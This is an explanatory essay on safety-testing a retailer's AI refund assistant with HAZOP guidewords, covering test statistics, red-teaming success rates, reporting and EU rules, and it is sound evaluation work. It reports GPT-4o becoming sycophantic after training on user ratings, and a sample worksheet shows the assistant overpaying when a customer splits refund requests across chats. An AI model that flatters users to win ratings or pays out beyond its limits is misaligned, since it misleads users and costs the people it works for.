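A list could also make people less imaginative, and the *STAR* template and the London clinic's "parked" discussion both give some support to this worry. Primatech's summary of Baybutt's critique includes the "deceptive sense of security" that comes from HAZOP's apparent structure. A table with an entry in every cell looks finished, so a manager may see no reason to pay for more testing.

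HAZOP includes the guideword "other than" to catch failures the other guidewords miss, but it looks weak in practice. In the retailer's table, its entries were a refund for a different item and a payment to the wrong card, both fairly obvious mistakes. People seem likely to write down the first wrong thing that comes to mind and move on.

A free session after the structured one is a better answer. By then the team knows the system well, and the facilitator can ask what still worries people without tying their answers to a node. But people who have just spent days on the table may keep thinking in its categories, so some of the live testing should go to people who have never seen it. If those testers find ten failures and three fit no cell, the retailer learns about those three failures and about the gaps in its list. A quarter of the testing time might be a reasonable start, though no experiment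 supports that share.

Real use of a deployed model will reveal failures that the guidewords missed. Pasman and Rogers warn in a companion paper that nobody can guarantee a HAZOP has covered every possibility, and they call it crucial to learn from near misses and upsets after the study ends.

### A system that keeps changing

Everyone at Moerdijk wrongly believed that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. The original tests had shown this to be true, but the catalyst's composition then changed over the years, and nobody repeated the tests.

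Chemical companies typically carry out a new HAZOP every five years, with a separate risk assessment for any design change in between (H2Tech, 2022). But a retailer might edit its AI assistant's instructions every week, and the developer might replace the model several times a year, so repeating the whole HAZOP after each change would be impractical.

It would also be unnecessary, because a model update leaves much of the table intact. For example, "Refunds on one order add up to more than 100 dollars" is still a deviation after the update, because what the retailer wants hasn't changed. The team's judgement that the assistant hands such cases to staff may no longer be correct, but the retailer can check this by rerunning its saved tests.

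Leveson recommends a way to decide when a change calls for more than that. During the hazard analysis, the team writes down the assumptions that safety depends on, and somebody then watches for signs that they no longer hold. At Moerdijk, checking for changes in the catalyst could have given a warning. The retailer's team might write down that the assistant can't see customers' photos and that only staff can add notes to an order.

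The following triggers are suggestions based on that idea.

| Change | What the retailer should repeat |
| --- | --- |
| The developer updates the model | All saved tests, then the review of any node where the results have changed |
| Someone edits the instructions | All saved tests, and a check of the edit against the design intent |
| The assistant gets a new tool or source of data | A guideword review of the new part and of every node that exchanges information with it |
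| The refund limit rises | The causes, severity and safeguards at the refund node |
| The assistant serves a new country or group of customers | The user message and reply nodes, with someone who knows those customers |
| An incident or complaint matches no entry in the table | The node concerned, and a search for similar gaps elsewhere |
| A year passes without a full review | The whole study, with some new people |

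Hong and colleagues' analysis of the trail chatbot also treated changing the model as a command that could come too early or too late. Developers who trust a new version too quickly may upgrade before checking how it works with the rest of the system, while developers overwhelmed with data may leave a bad version in place. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* lists related hazards in its AI tool, including rules that change between runs and documents attributed to different model versions. The retailer should therefore record the model version and exact instructions with every test result. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a change in behaviour came from a model update or from an edit to the instructions made the same day.

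Unannounced changes are harder to handle. A developer might adjust a rented model without telling its customers, or people might start using the assistant for something new. If the developer offers a version that doesn't change, the retailer should use it. Otherwise, it could run a small set of tests every day and treat a sudden change in the results as an update. The retailer can still use guidewords when changes are frequent, but it should keep the tests automatic and the table current.

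### Which approach suits which failure

Most of the grounds in this table are arguments, because few of these approaches have faced each other in a trial.

| Type of failure | Better-placed approach | Grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An action breaks a clear rule, such as a refund above the limit | Guidewords, followed by live tests | Argument: the rule gives each guideword a definite meaning |
| A fault lies in a part of the system that testers tend to ignore | Guidewords, if the plan includes that part | Indirect evidence: Feffer and colleagues found that testers with loose instructions often returned to the same risks |
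| Two faults disable each other's safeguards | Guidewords with a question about failed safeguards | Argument: the team already has the list of safeguards |
| Several unusual conditions combine | Automated tests | Arithmetic: one conversation can cover many pairs |
| Every part works as intended and the result is harmful | STPA | One fertiliser-plant comparison, which Leveson reports, and the reasoning of Heikkilä and colleagues |
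| An attacker adapts to the defences | Open-ended red-teaming | Argument: a fixed table cannot respond to a new defence |
| Odd wording confuses the model | Live testing, by people or programs | Argument: nobody can predict the reply from a diagram |
| Nobody on the team knows that the failure is possible | Free testing by outsiders, monitoring and limits on losses | The Moerdijk explosion, and the argument of Pasman and Rogers for resilience |
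| Behaviour gets worse after an update | Saved tests | Direct measurement: Yang and colleagues found that some updates made models less likely to meet requirements |

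## How should the findings be reported?

The retailer's finished table lists scenarios that six people considered credible, with severities judged by the same six. The team has tested only some of these scenarios live. A manager deciding whether to launch the assistant will probably want a number. Suppose the team decides that 18 of the refund node's 23 deviations need no action. Reporting that refunds are "78% safe" would be misleading, because the figure would change if the team had split one deviation into two, and the other five deviations might account for nearly all the losses. Nobody has measured how often any of the deviations happens, so the 78% isn't a success rate. It doesn't prove that refunds are safe either, since the team may have missed some deviations.

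The report should separate the team's judgements from the testers' observations and give enough detail for a reader to dispute either.

### How much to write down

In the early 1990s, Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operating companies about how they ran their HAZOPs, for a study commissioned by the UK's Health and Safety Executive. They interviewed people at seven of the companies and sent all ten a questionnaire. The answers about record-keeping fell into three levels, and a few companies mixed levels. The last column applies each level to the retailer, assuming that, of the 18 deviations that need no action, 13 are real hazards with adequate safeguards and five are harmless or not credible.

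| What the team records | Companies | Entries for the refund node |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only items that need action | A small minority | 5 |
| All hazards, including those the design already handles | A minority | 18 |
| Every guideword, even where the team found nothing | A minority | 28 |

Rushton and colleagues chose the companies to cover a range of sizes and activities, so these answers don't show what was typical of the industry.

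A list of actions is quick to read, but it leaves out the safeguards the team relied on. The retailer's payment software blocks any single refund above 100 dollars, and the team may have dismissed several deviations because of that block. If nobody records this, an engineer who later replaces the software won't know that the block mattered. Rushton and colleagues likewise argue that when a team studying a plant records the hazards the design already handles, engineers can check them against the design of the alarms and other protective equipment.

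Recording every guideword also lets an outsider check the study. If a cell is blank, a reader can't tell whether the team dismissed the deviation or forgot to consider it. But if the team writes "Not credible, because the assistant cannot see customers' photos", anyone who knows that the assistant gained access to photos last month can see that the entry is out of date. An engineer can likewise challenge the explanation beside the kerosene refinery's "Not a problem".

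A full record takes more time and paper. For Guiochet's second factory robot, it would have been 61 times as long as a list of recommendations. If 30 of the retailer's 168 cells lead to an action, and the recorder takes two minutes to word each of the other 138 while six people wait, the full record adds about 28 person-hours. A team that has to fill in every cell may also start typing "no hazard" without thinking. Rushton and colleagues warn that there is no simple link between how much a team records and how well it did the study, but they still conclude that incomplete records substantially undermine any attempt to check a HAZOP's quality.

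Full recording is probably worth the effort for nodes where the assistant can move money or reveal personal data. For the others, recording all hazards could be enough for the retailer. The IEC standard has a clause on establishing the recording method. The facilitator should choose one before the first session, because nobody will remember a hundred dismissed deviations afterwards.

### Scores that look like measurements

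Many teams rate scenarios on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. A team might rate each from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings to get a score. The ratings rank scenarios, but a 4 is not necessarily twice as likely or severe as a 2, so arithmetic on them can mislead.

Suppose severity 1 means a loss of 10 dollars, and each further level means ten times as much, up to 100,000 dollars at level 5. Likelihood 1 means once in a million chats, and each further level means ten times as often. These three scenarios would cost the retailer the same amount on average:

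| Likelihood | Severity | Expected loss per million chats | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (once) | 5 ($100,000) | $100,000 | 5 |
| 2 (10 times) | 4 ($10,000) | $100,000 | 8 |
| 3 (100 times) | 3 ($1,000) | $100,000 | 9 |

A manager who worked down the list by score would deal with the rare disaster last. Averaging severity is worse, because a node with one level-5 loss and one level-1 loss has the same average as a node with two level-3 losses. If each loss happened once, the first node's losses would cost 100,010 dollars and the second's would cost 2,000 dollars.

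Scores from different teams are even less comparable, because people attach different meanings to "likely" and "serious". The two hospital groups in the study by Shebl and colleagues disagreed about severity even when they had listed the same risk. If a new team reviews the assistant next year and gives lower scores on average, the assistant may be safer or the team may be more lenient.

The retailer should use the ratings only to decide which scenarios to look at first within one study. It should define each level in dollars or in harm to a customer, and report how many scenarios fall at each level. When people disagree, the retailer can keep every rating and the reasons for it, as *STAR* does, because separate ratings are more informative than a compromise. If the engineer rates a scenario 2 and the refunds specialist rates it 5, recording 3.5 hides the disagreement, which probably means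 one of them knows something the other doesn't.

### What a clean result is worth

Live tests produce real counts, and many of them will be zero. Suppose the testers run the kettle and lamp conversation 60 times, and each time the assistant correctly passes the second refund to staff. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the assistant fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

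(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Sixty clean runs give a bound of about 5%. If 200 customers a month return two items that together cost more than 100 dollars, the retailer can't rule out ten overpayments a month.

Kaur recommends that AI developers publish such bounds instead of just reporting that they observed no harmful outputs. For a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts still has a 59% chance of passing the same benchmark without a failure.

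The bound applies only to the test that produced it. If the retailer gets 60 clean runs for each of its 23 refund deviations, each deviation has a bound of 5%. Pooling all 1,380 runs gives a bound of 3/1,380, or 0.2%, but only on the average rate across this particular mix of tests. If every deviation really happened in 5% of runs, about one of the 23 would still have 60 clean runs by luck.

The runs also have to be independent. According to Kaur, a tester who sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply has run one trial, and counting it as a hundred is the most likely way to misuse the formula. Repeating the same wording also makes runs dependent, but less severely. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per wording and ρ measures how alike their results are. If the 60 runs are ten repeats of six wordings and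 ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 32 independent runs, and the bound rises to roughly 9%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and prefers a model that includes the dependence directly.

Developers don't always report enough for readers to calculate how often a model's responses fail. Anthropic reported that its older Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that went wrong, but not the share of responses, which matters because users receive individual responses. In nine published safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

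Even a well-calculated bound covers only the situations that the testers sampled. Sixty English conversations without a failure, for example, are weak evidence about how the model will respond to a customer who writes in Spanish a week later and attaches a photo. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions from real users. On a measure of similarity in wording, where identical texts score 1, the test prompts scored 0.18 when compared to each other and 0.057 when compared to the real questions. The real questions came from ordinary use, so this comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. But testers can't apply the bound to the failure rate in use unless they have some reason to think that their tests resemble real conversations.

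A test that finds no failures can still be good evidence about a model's harm rate. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%. Zero failures in 520 independent prompts multiplies the odds of the lower rate over the higher one by about 14. A single failure would still favour the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five on average.

The value of a clean result also depends on whether the test can detect the fault. Kaur recommends a positive control, a model that the testers already know is unsafe. If a round of attacks succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, a single failed round is nine-to-one evidence of safety. If it succeeds 85% of the time against safe models, a failed round is only 1.5-to-one evidence. The retailer can easily make a control by deleting the 100-dollar limit from a test copy's instructions.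 If that copy also refuses to refund the lamp, the original model's refusal is very weak evidence that it is safe.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. This matters here because testers who find failures will be tempted to turn them into percentages and compare them. The paper gives two conditions for a valid comparison. "Conceptual coherence" means that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and "measurement validity" means that each rate accurately measures its quantity.

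Their main example of incoherence is a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported that a new attack succeeded 89% of the time on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an established one. The new attack made 392 tries at each harmful request, and an automatic scorer picked the best answer for the final judgement. The established attack produced only one answer per request. If a request works one time in a hundred, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time.

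Chouldechova and colleagues then measured how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent plain harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness setting turned up, and 83% of the requests worked at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, the best had scored 88% on that model and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the success of the more sophisticated attacks seems to come from repeated attempts.

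A rate can also be invalid because the test questions are wrong. One published set included ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering one of them would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

Judges add errors of their own. If a judge catches a share *c* of the real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good answers, the reported rate for a model with true failure rate α is on average:

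reported rate = cα + f(1 − α)

Suppose two models both fail half the time. On the first, the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of good answers. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but it reports a failure rate of 60% for the first and 46% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two automatic judges frequently mistook a cautious style of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each method of attack.

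The retailer should be especially careful about comparing its guideword testers with its open-ended testers in this way. The two groups would be trying to cause different failures under different instructions, and Feffer and colleagues found that instructions alone can shift the rate. For a comparison, both groups would need the same deviations, the same number of tries and the same judge.

The retailer doesn't need a failure rate for most of the table. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that a lot of red-teaming is meant to provide an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure can happen. One transcript in which the assistant overpays is enough to justify a fix. The report should include the transcript and the number of tries it took, so that readers can see how hard the failure was to produce.

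### Doubts without a number

Findings that rest on judgement are easy to overrule, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company had updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of how the update got through the company's checks.

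Before the launch, the automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced staff had also talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discourage it.

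OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches on qualitative signals if necessary, even when A/B results look good.

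The favourable metrics were weaker evidence than they appeared. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. The company's A/B tests also rely partly on such ratings, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in them. The retailer could make the same mistake with customer satisfaction scores, which would probably rise if the assistant started overpaying refunds.

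This is one case, and OpenAI chose it because the doubters turned out to be right. The company doesn't report how often its testers feel that a model is slightly off and nothing bad happens, so the case can't show how much weight such impressions deserve in general. It does suggest that testers should record them more specifically. A manager can do little with "felt slightly off". A tester who had to name a deviation might have written "more agreement than intended", and someone could have built a test for that in a day or two, though this is easy to say in hindsight. The retailer can at least require testers to submit each doubt with an example conversation, a guess at what is wrong and a test that would settle it. If a manager then decides to launch anyway, the report should give the manager's name and reasons.

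### What officials ask for

Developers of general-purpose AI can sign a European Union code of practice, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. It lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers the few companies that make the most advanced models, so it wouldn't apply to the retailer, though it might apply to the developer of the retailer's model. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

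The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to identify risks through a structured process and write scenarios for each risk. They must also include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. The Code allows estimates in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, which a guideword team could produce.

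Before releasing a model, the developer has to send the EU's AI Office a report. Several of the required items would suit the retailer too:

- how the developer intends the model to behave, including the standing instructions it reads before each conversation
- why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold
- the results of every relevant evaluation, and how the developer ran and scored it
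- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation
- the access and resources that the evaluators had

Random samples of transcripts are an easy protection against selective quotation, because a tester who chooses which transcripts to quote will naturally pick the most dramatic or most flattering ones. The Code also gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations and mentions agreement between raters as one sign that an evaluation is sound.

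International standards for red-teaming are less settled. In November 2025, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published a specification on testing AI systems in general (ISO/IEC, 2025). They had registered a project for a companion document on red-teaming that April, and its planned scope includes procedures for documenting and reporting findings. Another ISO/IEC proposal covers text-based generative AI and the interpretation of test results. National AI institutes have also been working on shared guidance, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the completion of their first best-practice document in July 2026.

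AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. The signatories want evaluators to disclose their methods, findings and access, and to accept no payment that depends on what they find. They also want companies to encourage evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's staff. This last request is the most relevant to a guideword study, because a report that gives only the agreed version can make the team appear to agree when it didn't.

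### A reporting list

The following list draws on these requirements and on the problems described above.

| Item | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions | The design intent for each node, the guidewords, and the exact instructions that the testers received |
| Team | Each person's job and experience, who helped design the system, who led the sessions, and any entries that came from a language model |
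| Hours | Person-hours of preparation, meetings and testing, with the time spent on each node |
| Model version | The model, its settings, the retailer's instructions, the connected tools and the dates of testing |
| Cells skipped | Every skipped cell, and whether it made no sense, repeated another cell or fell victim to lack of time |
| Tests | What counted as a failure, who judged it, the number of runs and wordings, the number of failures and the result of any positive control |
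| Disagreements | Separate ratings and reasons, including doubts that nobody could turn into a test |
| Actions | What someone will do, who will do it and by when, and any recommendation that managers rejected, with their reasons |

A second person should check each action before it is closed. At a large majority of the companies that Rushton and colleagues surveyed, the operating staff or the project engineer closed the HAZOP and its actions, and only a few companies had someone else verify the closure. At the retailer, someone who did not make the repair should rerun the test before anyone marks the action as finished.

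This is how the entry for the kettle and lamp might look. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Node and deviation | Refund action. More, amount: refunds on one order add up to more than 100 dollars |
| Design intent | The assistant refunds at most 100 dollars in total on an order and passes anything above that to staff |
| Possible causes | The model reads the limit as applying to each refund, or a new chat has no record of an earlier refund |
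| Consequences | A loss of 30 dollars in the test case, and more if customers learn to split their requests |
| Existing safeguards | The payment software blocks single refunds above 100 dollars but does not check the total |
| Severity | Moderate (five people). Serious (the refunds specialist, who expects customers to share the trick online) |
| Test in one chat | No failures in 60 runs, using six wordings ten times each. Upper bound about 5%, or roughly 9% if repeats of a wording behave alike |
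| Test across two chats | 7 failures in 20 runs (35%, with a 95% interval of 15% to 59%) |
| Positive control | With the limit deleted from the instructions, the assistant overpaid in 19 of 20 runs in one chat |
| Not tested | Other languages, photos, and requests made on different days |
| Version | Model snapshot of September 14, instructions version 31, tests run September 21 to 23 |
| Time | Six people for 25 minutes, plus nine hours of testing |
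| Disagreement | The designer thinks that better memory would fix the problem. The payments specialist wants a limit that does not depend on the model |
| Action | The software engineer will make the payment software enforce the total for each order by October 9. An internal auditor will then rerun all three tests |

The retailer should keep this entry private until the repair is in place, because it explains how to get an undeserved refund. But an open-ended delay would let a company hide an embarrassing result. The EU's Code offers a possible compromise. A developer can't delay an outside evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings without exceptional reasons, such as a disclosure that would materially increase the risk.
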